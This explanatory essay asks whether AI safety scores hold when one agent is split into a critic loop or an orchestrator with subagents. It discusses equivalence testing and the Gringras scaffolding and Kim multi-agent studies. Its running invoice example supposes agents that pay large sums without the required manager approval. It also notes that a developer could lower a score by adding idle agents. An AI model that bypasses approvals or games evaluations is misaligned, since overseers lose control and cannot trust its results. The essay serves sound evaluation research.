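# Do safety scores stay the same when an AI system is split into subagents?

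## What a safety score measures and what changes when a system is split

A safety evaluation estimates what harm an AI system could do, or how often it misbehaves. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, record what it does and summarize the results as a number. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, these numbers shape pre-deployment evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards (the documents that developers publish alongside a model). *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) notes that most safety benchmarks test a bare language model, which receives a prompt and returns an answer. In use, the same model often works as an agent, which runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, and chooses its own next action. It may also be one of several agents that share a job. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and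 colleagues, 2025) warned that developers were testing systems in isolation even though those systems would soon interact with each other. Whether a score from one arrangement holds in another depends partly on how the systems behave and partly on how evaluators score them.

Suppose a company wants a model to process forty supplier invoices. The model has to match each invoice to a purchase order and pay the ones that match, and a manager must approve any payment above €10,000. The company can set this up in at least three ways without changing the model.

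In the simplest arrangement, a single agent reads the rule and all forty invoices, looks up the orders, writes to the manager about the large payments and makes the transfers.

The company could add a critic. After the agent drafts a list of payments, the software calls the same model again with instructions to look for mistakes in the draft, then sends the objections back to the agent before any money moves.

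Or it could use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator has four subagents, agents that receive part of a task from another agent and report back. One extracts amounts and account numbers from the invoices, one matches invoices to orders, one checks the suppliers' details and one makes the payments.

A model's scaffold is the code and prompts around it. The scaffold determines what input the model receives, when the software calls it and what happens to its output. A configuration is one complete arrangement of model, scaffold, number of agents, roles, tools, memory and budget. The company is choosing among three configurations of the same model.

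### What a split changes

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) defines an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they act on, C is the communication topology, and Ω is the orchestration policy. The communication topology determines who can send messages to whom. In a star, all messages pass through the orchestrator; in a chain, each agent hands its work to the next; in a mesh, every agent can write to every other. The orchestration policy determines how the system combines the subagents' outputs, whether the orchestrator can overrule them, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops.

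| Element | One agent | Agent with a critic | Orchestrator with four subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (A) | One, with every tool and the whole history | One model in two roles | Five, each with its own instructions, tools and memory |
| Environment (E) | Invoices, order database, bank, manager | The same | The same |
| Topology (C) | No messages between agents | Draft out, objections back | Star |
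| Orchestration policy (Ω) | None needed | Whether an objection blocks a payment, and when the loop ends | How to divide the work, whom to overrule, what to remember, when to stop |

Kim and colleagues also divide each agent into a language model that does the reasoning, the tools it can call, a memory, and a decision function that maps the history so far to the next action. Splitting the system changes every part except the language model. In the invoice team, only one subagent can pay, and its history may contain little more than a list of amounts and account numbers. If the orchestrator doesn't pass on the €10,000 rule, the paying subagent chooses its next action without that rule in its history. The same model may therefore make different decisions, even when the bank and the invoices are the same.

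The number of agents in a system depends partly on how the system is described, and so does any score that depends on that number. Kim and colleagues count a model that reflects on its own work inside one loop as a single agent, because the reasoning happens in one place. By that definition, a critic is a second agent only if it has its own loop and history. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, classifies the loop between a writer and a critic as a multi-agent architecture. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "delegating tasks to other agents" among the things an AI agent may do, so an evaluator could log an orchestrator and everything below it as one agent, treating the subagents as tools.

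### Capability, propensity and risk

Three kinds of number go by the name of safety score, and a split can move them in different ways.

A capability score measures what a system can do when it tries. In the example, it might be the share of invoices that the system matches to the correct order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say roughly that a model can do X if it would usually succeed at X if it tried, unfavourable background conditions aside. The "if it tried" condition makes capability hard to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on an occasion, and a test records only performance. That is why Jo and Wilson (2025), in a position paper on the theory of capability, call a benchmark result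 an inference rather than a direct measurement. Concluding that a system can do the job because it matched 34 invoices correctly requires assumptions about what being able to do the job involves.

A propensity score measures how often a system behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise. An example is how often it pays a large invoice without asking the manager, although the manager is available. To measure this cleanly, the evaluator has to rule out inability as the explanation. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a concrete task in a mock workplace, using scenarios designed so that the agent's actions reflect its choices rather than the limits of its skill.

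Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduces benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions outside one's competence. Systems with similar capability profiles performed differently on tasks because their propensities differed, and the differences were predictable. A critic that makes the invoice system more hesitant could therefore lower its capability score without making it worse at matching invoices.

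A risk score estimates the probability and severity of harm from a system in a stated use, the two quantities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) combines in its definition of risk. For the company, it might be the expected yearly loss from payments that no manager approved. The score depends on both capability and propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the point that judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. The estimate also needs facts that no test of the model can supply. A system that skips approval in two cases out of a hundred is a small risk if the company's bank blocks large transfers and a bigger one if it doesn't. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's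 code of practice for general-purpose models requires providers to examine model propensities and affordances as sources of risk, in addition to capabilities. Affordances are roughly what a system has the means and permission to do, and splitting the system can redistribute them even if it adds none.

### Four meanings of "the same functionality"

The question of whether one agent and a team with the same functionality should get the same score could refer to any of four comparisons.

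People who call the split system the "same" system might mean that every role uses the same model weights. This is the easiest condition to check and the weakest, because a subagent that makes payments can share the single agent's weights and still act on quite different information.

Matching the two systems might mean giving them the same tools and permissions. The invoice team as a whole can do everything the single agent can, but no member can do all of it alone, so an evaluator has to decide whether to match the whole system or each agent.

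A third meaning is the same inference budget: the tokens, model calls, time or money that the system may spend on a task. Matching systems on one of these may not match them on the others. Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum total number of iterations, which left each member of a team with fewer than a lone agent had. Systems that use equal numbers of tokens may also cost different amounts. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that two systems can produce the same text at different prices, because a single agent can reuse stored computations for everything it has already read, while separate instances each have to process the shared material again.

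The strictest meaning is the same input-output behaviour. Li gives it a precise form. Turning a multi-agent system M into a single agent Φ(M) is "behaviourally faithful" if, for every task τ and every output y,

P_M(y | τ) = P_Φ(M)(y | τ),

so that the two systems give each possible answer with the same probability. Li argues that such a conversion exists exactly when three conditions hold: the agents' exchanges can go in sequence without losing information, every agent works from one shared history with no private state, and all agents use the same underlying model. A chain of agents qualifies, and so does the writer with a critic. Debates between opponents do not, nor do agents that sample answers independently or hold private information. The invoice team resembles a router with workers, an architecture that Li counts as convertible. It stops qualifying once the paying subagent sees only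 what the orchestrator chooses to send.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves a similar result by a different argument. It assumes that all agents share a model, that tools return the same result for the same input, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that the model's random choices are either absent or shared. Under these assumptions, one agent playing all the roles in turn produces transcripts with the same distribution as the team's. This is because both systems give the same model the same instructions and history at every step, so if their transcripts agree up to one step, they agree at the next.

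Li tested the conversion on three small teams built on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 percentage points, and the converted systems used about half the tokens. This does not confirm that the conversion is faithful, although Li takes it as confirmation. The definition requires matching probabilities on every task, and two systems can get the same share of answers right while failing on different questions. On the coding benchmark, Li checked only that the code was syntactically valid, and both systems scored 100%. The experiment also did not test safety, where rare outputs are often the ones that matter.

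*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) claims that any multi-agent system can become a single program with the same external behaviour, with only a modest (polynomial) increase in computation. This claim and the limits in Li seem to conflict, but they can both be true, because a single program can keep five separate memories and call the model five times, hiding from each call what the others know. A single agent with one shared history can't do that. Li's conditions concern such differences inside a system, whereas the claim about programs counts the whole system as one program however it works inside.

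Whether splitting a system can change its safety score depends on which of the four meanings of "the same functionality" is used. If it means the same input-output behaviour, any score computed from inputs and outputs must be the same for both configurations, so there is nothing to test. If it means the same weights, tools or budget, the scores could differ, and whether they do has to be tested. Kim and colleagues held prompts, tools and computation constant and found that task performance changed by anything from −70.0% to +80.8% relative to a single agent. A comparison therefore has to state what it holds fixed.

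### Three reasons a score can move

Let c be the configuration, t the test, and R the record of every action and outcome in one run. R varies from run to run with probability distribution P(R | c, t). A scoring rule h turns each record into a number, and the published score is the average of h(R). Three things can change the score after a split.

The system may behave differently. With the same test and scoring rule, the team may pay large invoices without approval more or less often than the single agent did, in which case P has changed because c has changed.

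Splitting a system may change the test itself. One of the scaffolds in Gringras's experiments broke multiple-choice questions into parts for subagents and dropped the answer options, so the subagents were in effect answering open-ended questions. Scores under that scaffold fell by 7.3 percentage points on average, and not all of that drop can be attributed to a change in how safe the models are.

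Or the evaluator may combine the results differently. The logged actions and losses are the same, but h now divides by the number of agents or steps instead of the number of runs.

Splitting a system nearly always changes what each subagent reads, so a different score may reflect a changed test rather than changed behaviour. To tell which, it helps to ask whether the missing material would be there in actual use. Answer options appear only in the exam, so the effect of losing them reveals little about deployment. But the company does have the €10,000 rule, and if it gets lost on the way to the subagent that makes payments, that is a real failure of the whole system, even though that subagent followed every instruction it received.

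An evaluator can check for the causes one at a time. Applying both scoring rules to the same saved log isolates the effect of the arithmetic, because the logged behaviour is fixed. Restoring the wording and answer options that the scaffold removed isolates much of the effect of changing the test. Any difference that remains after both checks is probably due to a change in behaviour.

### Scoring invariance and behavioural invariance

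The idea that a score should stay the same combines two requirements, which this section calls scoring invariance and behavioural invariance, though these labels are not standard. Scoring invariance means that the same record of actions and outcomes gets the same score, however anyone names or counts the parts. It is a requirement on the rule h, and an evaluator can test it without running a model. Behavioural invariance means that a system acts equally safely in two configurations. This is an empirical claim about P, and only experiments can support it.

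The nearest established idea comes from psychology. A test has measurement invariance, in the definition by Meredith (1993) that *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) reproduces, if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X is the test result, ξ the hidden trait that the test should measure, g the group a person belongs to, and F the distribution of results. Two people with the same degree of extraversion should have the same chance of each score, whichever language they speak. Without this property a comparison of groups isn't valid, since a gap might come from the test. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) extends the requirement to AI models and to the settings in which companies deploy them, and it is a small step to let g stand for the configuration. Scoring invariance is narrower than Meredith's condition and easier to verify, because it starts from a record that anyone can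 read and not from a trait that nobody can observe. A test can satisfy it and still lack measurement invariance, as when a scaffold drops the answer options and the evaluator scores the resulting answers by one consistent rule.

Suppose that in one run the invoice system pays €14,000 without approval, and an evaluator reports the share of agents that broke the rule. If the system is logged as one agent, the figure is 100%. If it is logged as an orchestrator and four subagents, one of which made the payment, the figure is 20%, and adding five idle agents would lower it to 10%. The payment is the same in every case, so the drop doesn't show that the system is safer, and a developer could produce it on purpose. The result about compiling many agents into one program supports this conclusion. If a team and a single program can have identical transcripts, a score that differs between them depends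 on how the system is labelled. A failure of scoring invariance is therefore a measurement fault, which the evaluator should fix before making any comparisons.

Now suppose that the scoring is sound, and that over many runs the single agent skips approval for 2% of large payments and the team for 9%. Behavioural invariance has failed, but the scores should differ, because the team is the more dangerous way to use the model. A method that forced the scores to agree would hide this from the company. Hammond and colleagues give a more general reason to expect such gaps, which is that groups of agents may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that can't be attributed to any single member.

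There are reasons to doubt behavioural invariance even before testing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young examine a similar assumption, which they call scaffold-generalization, that a bare model's answers to a questionnaire carry over to an agent built on that model. For this to hold, behaviour would have to stay the same despite differences in the inputs the model receives, the outputs available to it, its continuing interaction with the environment, and its internal processing, which the scaffold shapes through prompts and memory. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. The change they consider is also larger than splitting a single agent into a team, since the agent and the team both already have tools and feedback. Even so, the invoice team differs from the single agent in all four respects. Its members each read less, have fewer tools, get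 some of their feedback through the orchestrator, and work from narrower instructions.

No experiment can show that two safety scores are exactly equal, because two samples of runs will differ by chance. Evaluators who want to claim behavioural invariance therefore need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they agree in advance to treat as no difference. Gringras set a margin of two percentage points in either direction before collecting data. Without a margin, evaluators may conclude that the single agent and the team behave the same when the study was just too small to detect a gap.

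## When splitting alters the test instead of the behaviour

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras set out to measure how much scaffolds change a model's safety, but the resulting finding is largely about safety tests. A blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes how Gringras traced the 7.3-point drop under one scaffold and found the missing answer options by accident.

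The March 2026 version of the paper reported 62,808 scored evaluations, and the version of 1 October 2026 reports 60,112. Most of the missing evaluations are answers to one benchmark that had been attributed to Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras dropped them because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. Several results also changed, and the blog post, which uses the March figures, makes some claims that the October version no longer supports.

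### The experiment

Gringras ran 2,617 test cases from four safety benchmarks on six models that were current in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Benchmark | Cases | What counts as safe | Safe answers with no scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | Choosing the correct option, which is "unknown" when the text doesn't settle the question | 90.8% |
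| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer over common misconceptions | 83.5% |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusal) | 500 | Answering harmless requests and refusing unsafe ones | 74.5% |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an answer that resists the user's stated opinion | 33.8% |

Each model answered each question in four configurations. In the baseline, it received the question in a single call. In the ReAct scaffold, it alternated between reasoning and using tools (a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function limited to the prompt). The critic scaffold called the same model again, with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements in the first answer, and allowed one revision. In the map-reduce scaffold, which is the closest to an orchestrator with subagents, the model broke the question into sub-questions, answered each one in a separate call, and combined the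 answers in a final call.

Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main analysis and the equivalence margin in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The study departed from this plan by adding Mistral Large 2 and the sycophancy questions, and by replacing the registered statistical model with a simpler logistic regression. A configuration error also capped scaffolded answers at 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048.

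Software scored 80.7% of the answers by comparing the chosen option with a key. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the rest, which all came from XSTest and OR-Bench. The pipeline first removed traces of the scaffold and any mention of which model had written the answer, to keep the judge from favouring any configuration.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

When an ordinary significance test finds no difference between a bare model and a scaffolded one, the study may have been too small to detect any. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes such a result as an absence of evidence for a difference, which people routinely misread as evidence that there is none. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, warns that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". A developer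 who wanted to report no difference could therefore run a small test.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the scaffolded and baseline safety rates differ by at least a margin m unless the data show otherwise. Let Δ be the scaffolded rate minus the baseline rate. The standard procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, uses two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis Δ ≤ −m and one of Δ ≥ m. Rejecting both, each at a 5% error rate, is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for Δ that lies entirely between −m and m. A small study has a wide interval and will usually fail, so an equivalence claim needs a large enough sample.

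The margin has to be based on something other than the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Researchers who measure lower back pain on a 100-millimetre scale treat 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters, because that is when patients start to say they feel slightly better. Gringras had no such reference point, and chose two percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. That seems reasonable for a benchmark on which models score 75%, but it is less reasonable for rare failures. If a single agent skips the manager's approval for 2% of large payments, a two-point margin would let a team skip it for almost 4% and still count as equivalent.

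Some researchers calculate a margin from their data instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data would support, arguing that this removes the researchers' discretion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also calculates margins from its data, but says they are "exclusion bounds", which rule out effects above a certain size without establishing equivalence. This seems the better reading, because showing that an effect is smaller than four points doesn't establish whether three points would matter.

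### Pooled results

Across the four benchmarks, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time on their own, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

ReAct and the critic both pass the equivalence test, with 90% intervals of −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic. Map-reduce is far outside the margin, with a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras converts that drop into a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine that equals 1 divided by the difference in rates. Here it is 1/0.073, or one additional unsafe answer for about every 14 questions.

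The ReAct and critic results are also statistically significant, which is compatible with passing because their intervals exclude zero but stay within two points of it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that with more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will show up as a difference. The scaffolds probably lowered the pooled score, but by less than the two-point margin. With a one-point margin, neither scaffold would have passed, since both intervals extend below −1.

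### One question on its way through map-reduce

In an invented question in the style of BBQ, Robert and Margaret have both applied for a job at a library, and the text doesn't mention their skills. Who is bad with computers: (A) Robert, (B) not answerable, or (C) Margaret? The correct answer is B. A bare model receives the text, question and options together, and option B suggests that the text may not contain the answer.

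Under map-reduce, the first call breaks the question into sub-questions, which might be "What does the text say about the applicants?" and "Which applicant is more likely to struggle with computers?" Separate calls to the model, the workers, then answer them. The worker that gets the second question has no option B, and the wording encourages a guess. Suppose it answers "Margaret". The final call receives that answer along with the original question and its three options, and has to pick a letter. It can still pick B, but it now has a worker's answer that points to C.

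Gringras searched three sets of worker prompts for option labels and found them in 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125. According to the March version, the workers still received their safety instructions, so splitting had removed part of the test. This had a large effect on some scores. DeepSeek's biased choices on BBQ questions with no settled answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. The pooled rate on TruthfulQA fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, although Gringras had predicted that scaffolds would make no difference there.

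### The same questions with and without options

In a separate experiment, Gringras measured how much the answer format matters by giving five models the same 220 questions, once as multiple choice and once open-ended. Two of the five question sets were controls, one made up of factual questions about AI and the other taken from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap (points) |
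|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety benchmarks, the open-ended versions scored about 5 to 20 points higher. Lenient scoring could explain this, because a language model judged the open-ended answers while software checked the multiple-choice ones against a key. In the blog post, Gringras replies that a lenient judge would have raised the control scores too. The October version concedes that this doesn't settle the question, because the judge followed a different rubric for each benchmark and may have been lenient on only some of them. The control's one-point gap between formats is also weak evidence against leniency, because the control has only ten questions and 100 answers in each format, so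 one point is a single answer.

The cause hardly matters for comparing configurations. The same models scored quite differently on the same questions when the format changed, so an evaluator who compared a single agent's multiple-choice score with a team's open-ended score could find a gap this large even if the agent and the team behaved identically.

Smaller choices can have effects just as large. The BBQ gap was 16.2 points in the March version and 4.8 in the October version. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before choosing an option, and when Gringras changed the software to take the last option the model named, its BBQ score with no scaffold rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks, the software sometimes misread the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Correcting this error reduced the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15.

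### How much of the drop comes from the missing options

Scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA were about five points higher with open-ended questions than with multiple-choice ones, whereas map-reduce lowered scores on the two benchmarks by about 8 and 19 points, respectively. Turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. A more plausible explanation is a mismatch within the scaffold, in which workers answer without seeing the options and the final call then has to choose one of them.

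The format experiment did not test that explanation either. The blog post reports that the effect of map-reduce disappears when the format stays the same, and concludes that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". But every call in that experiment received the full question, as the October version points out. The experiment therefore shows that splitting the work into several calls is fairly harmless when each call gets the full question, but not what happens when part of the question is lost.

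A variant of map-reduce that passed the options on to every worker gives better evidence. The share of the loss that it recovers is

recovery = (score with options kept − map-reduce score) / (baseline score − map-reduce score).

In the March version, Opus 4.6 scored 89.0% with no scaffold, 75.0% under map-reduce and 87.5% under map-reduce when the workers kept the answer options. Keeping the options therefore recovered 12.5 of the 14 points lost, or 89%. The recovery was 40% for GPT-5.2, with DeepSeek and Mistral in between. A small comparison in the October version gave a similar result. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but 4 under one built with LangChain, a commercial framework, in which the workers also received the original question.

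So the missing options probably account for much of the loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but not all of it, at least for GPT-5.2. More than half of that model's loss remained when the options were restored. Breaking up the question may have made its reasoning worse, which would also happen in real use. Nobody can yet divide the full 7.3 points this way, because the variant covered only two of the four benchmarks.

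Unreadable answers also lowered the measured safety scores. The software couldn't extract an option from 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce, compared with 0.3% at baseline, and the main analysis counts those answers as unsafe. Leaving them out shrinks Opus's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. A company that needs a usable answer may well want to count them as failures, but they aren't evidence of bias or untruthfulness.

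### What pooling hides

ReAct and the critic appear to have almost no effect in the pooled figures, but not in the results for each benchmark. The changes below are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that pass the equivalence test.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21* | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28* | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63* | +4.13 | −19.35 |
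| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48* | +6.68 |

Only four of the twelve comparisons pass. The critic's pooled change of −0.8 is mostly a large loss on BBQ offset by gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy, so a different mix of questions would have changed the result. The blog post itself calls the critic's overall equivalence "misleading".

The critic's loss on BBQ seems to be a real change in behaviour. Some BBQ questions have an answer in the text, and a model just told to look for bias may answer "unknown" anyway. Gringras tested this with chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. The most aggressive wording about bias lowered BBQ scores in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Aggressive wording about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by up to 18.7 points. The wording may not explain everything, since even a chain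 with neutral instructions raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 10.3 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by 4.4. But a company using a critic with similar instructions could expect it to overturn some correct answers, whatever the format of the test.

Map-reduce's result on sycophancy shows why the kind of statistical test matters. The average change of 0.24 points is not significant, but equivalence isn't established either, because the 90% interval (−1.54 to +2.07) extends just past the margin. The average also hides large changes in opposite directions. Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

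Gringras looked for a reason in the sub-questions that the models wrote. The sycophancy questions include a description of the user, and the models sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into their sub-questions. Opus did this for about half of the questions. It resisted the user's view on 18.7% of those questions, compared with 46.0% of the rest. This suggests that splitting a task can pass social pressure along to the workers. However, the analysis was exploratory, and Opus may have copied these details more often on questions where it would have agreed with the user anyway. DeepSeek copied them even more often than Opus but lost only 4.2 points.

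A model's average score on a benchmark can stay stable even when many of the verdicts on its individual answers change. In 14.8% of all comparisons between a scaffolded answer and the bare model's answer to the same question, one was judged safe and the other unsafe. On the questions of fact about AI, map-reduce moved the average by less than one point but changed the verdict on 30.9% of the answers.

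### Variance shares and reliability

Gringras also analysed the variation in all 60,112 outcomes. The choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1% of it and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%. The small share for scaffolds does not by itself show that they barely matter.

That would be a mistake, as a rough calculation shows. The variance share is the variance between the group averages divided by the total variance. As proportions, the four pooled safety rates have a variance of about 0.0009. Individual answers, which are either safe or unsafe, have a variance of about 0.19. The ratio is about 0.4%, close to the published figure. One configuration can therefore produce an extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions and add almost nothing to the total variance, because individual answers already vary so much. The benchmark's share largely reflects the difference between models' scores on sycophancy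 and BBQ, about 34% and 91%, which may depend more on how strict the tests are than on safety. Interactions between scaffold and benchmark explain 1.5% of the variance, three times as much as the scaffold alone, which is consistent with the opposite signs in the table above. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the gap between the best and worst configurations was 47.5 points.

A related question is whether one overall safety score can rank models reliably. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing, answers this by asking how much of the difference between models would survive a change of scaffolds and benchmarks. The coefficient is

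G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_ms/4 + σ²_mb/4 + σ²_msb/16),

where σ²_m is the variance in models' true average safety and the other terms are the variances from models responding differently to scaffolds, to benchmarks and to combinations of the two. The divisors come from averaging over four scaffolding conditions and four benchmarks. A value of 1 would mean that the ranking is entirely dependable, and 0 that it is noise.

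Gringras estimates G at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which covers nearly everything from useless to very good. The analysis included only five models because Gemini lacked sycophancy scores, and dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. In March the estimate was 0.000, and the blog post concluded that no composite score built from these data has any reliability. The October version concludes only that the data can't support using such a score for deployment decisions, and the data justify no stronger conclusion. G also concerns how models rank against each other, so it would not fall if every model lost ten points under a scaffold, even though all of them would have become less safe.

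### Limits of the study

All four benchmarks are proxies that measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal in answers to questions. None of them tests for deception, dangerous capabilities or harmful actions in a real environment, and none tests whether an agent with tools will refuse a harmful task once another agent has divided it up. Gringras suspects that tests of more serious risks are at least as sensitive to format. That is plausible, but many of those tests are already open-ended, so they may not have the problem of lost answer options.

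Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Small decisions about prompts and answer extraction could have favoured it. The map-reduce results show no sign of this, as Opus had the largest pooled loss of any model, at 15.5 points. Without Opus, the overall drop under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small ReAct and critic effects are no longer statistically significant. An independent replication with a different pipeline would be more convincing than leaving one model out.

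The scaffolds are also simple and use Gringras's own prompts, and scaffold design can greatly affect safety scores. *AgentBreeder*, which searches automatically through scaffolds, found designs that raised safety benchmark performance by 79.4% on average without reducing capability. When it searched for unsafe designs instead, it found unusually unsafe scaffolds. One critic scoring within two points of the bare model is therefore weak evidence about how a critic with different instructions would score.

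## How splitting changes measured capability

Splitting a task can change how much of it a model gets done, even if the scaffold passes on every instruction and answer option. Several agents can search in different directions at once, and each starts with a short history, which helps because models tend to make more mistakes as they accumulate text. But the agents get information about each other's work only through messages, which leave things out and use tokens that a single agent could have used on the task.

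Kim and colleagues published execution traces that show both sides. In Finance Agent, a benchmark of entry-level analyst work, a single agent researching a merger searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, but its research wasn't broad enough. A team assigned the news, the filings and the effects on operations to three separate agents, and an orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

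### Results from 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues ran nine models, all now more than a year old, on six benchmarks in five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents whose answers the software joined, a star of agents around an orchestrator, a mesh of agents that debated each other, and a hybrid of star and mesh. Anthropic withdrew one model before it could be run on the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

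| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

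The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, but almost none of the individual results were close to that average. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and planning to whether the parts of a task can be done independently. Their complexity score would not have predicted this contrast, because it is almost the same for the two benchmarks (0.407 and 0.419).

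They also report that, compared with a single agent, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in execution traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. By the paper's average success rates, the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, the orchestrated team 53.7% and the independent agents 63.0%. An orchestrator that checks its subagents' work does seem to prevent some failures, but far fewer than the amplification figures suggest. The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because their answers were never compared or put to a vote.

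### The 45% rule

The best-known result of the study is that teams stop paying off once a single agent scores above roughly 45%. It comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's score. If z is the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average, the estimated benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z.

This is zero at z = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. The idea is plausible because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead.

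The statistical support for the exact threshold is weak. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the second coefficient held fixed, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench also fits the threshold poorly, since its single agents averaged well below 45% and adding an orchestrator still made performance worse.

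The full regression predicts scores only modestly well, explaining about 37% of the variation across configurations left out of the fit (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. Of the four versions Kim and colleagues compare, the full one has the worst AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters. It is better at ranking designs, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, but they acknowledge that it has trouble predicting absolute scores on a new benchmark.

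Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, describe a trap for anyone who looks for such a threshold by plotting a team's gain against the single agent's score. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, so a lucky single-agent run raises one axis and lowers the other. If a share r of the variation in measured scores is real and the rest is noise, and the true slope is β, the plot will show a slope of

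rβ − (1 − r).

If r = 0.8 and the gain from using a team had no true relationship to the baseline score, the slope would still be −0.2, and teams would seem to help weak agents more than strong ones. Kim and colleagues predicted scores instead of gains, but their regression may have a similar problem, because the baseline is both a predictor and the outcome in the single-agent rows.

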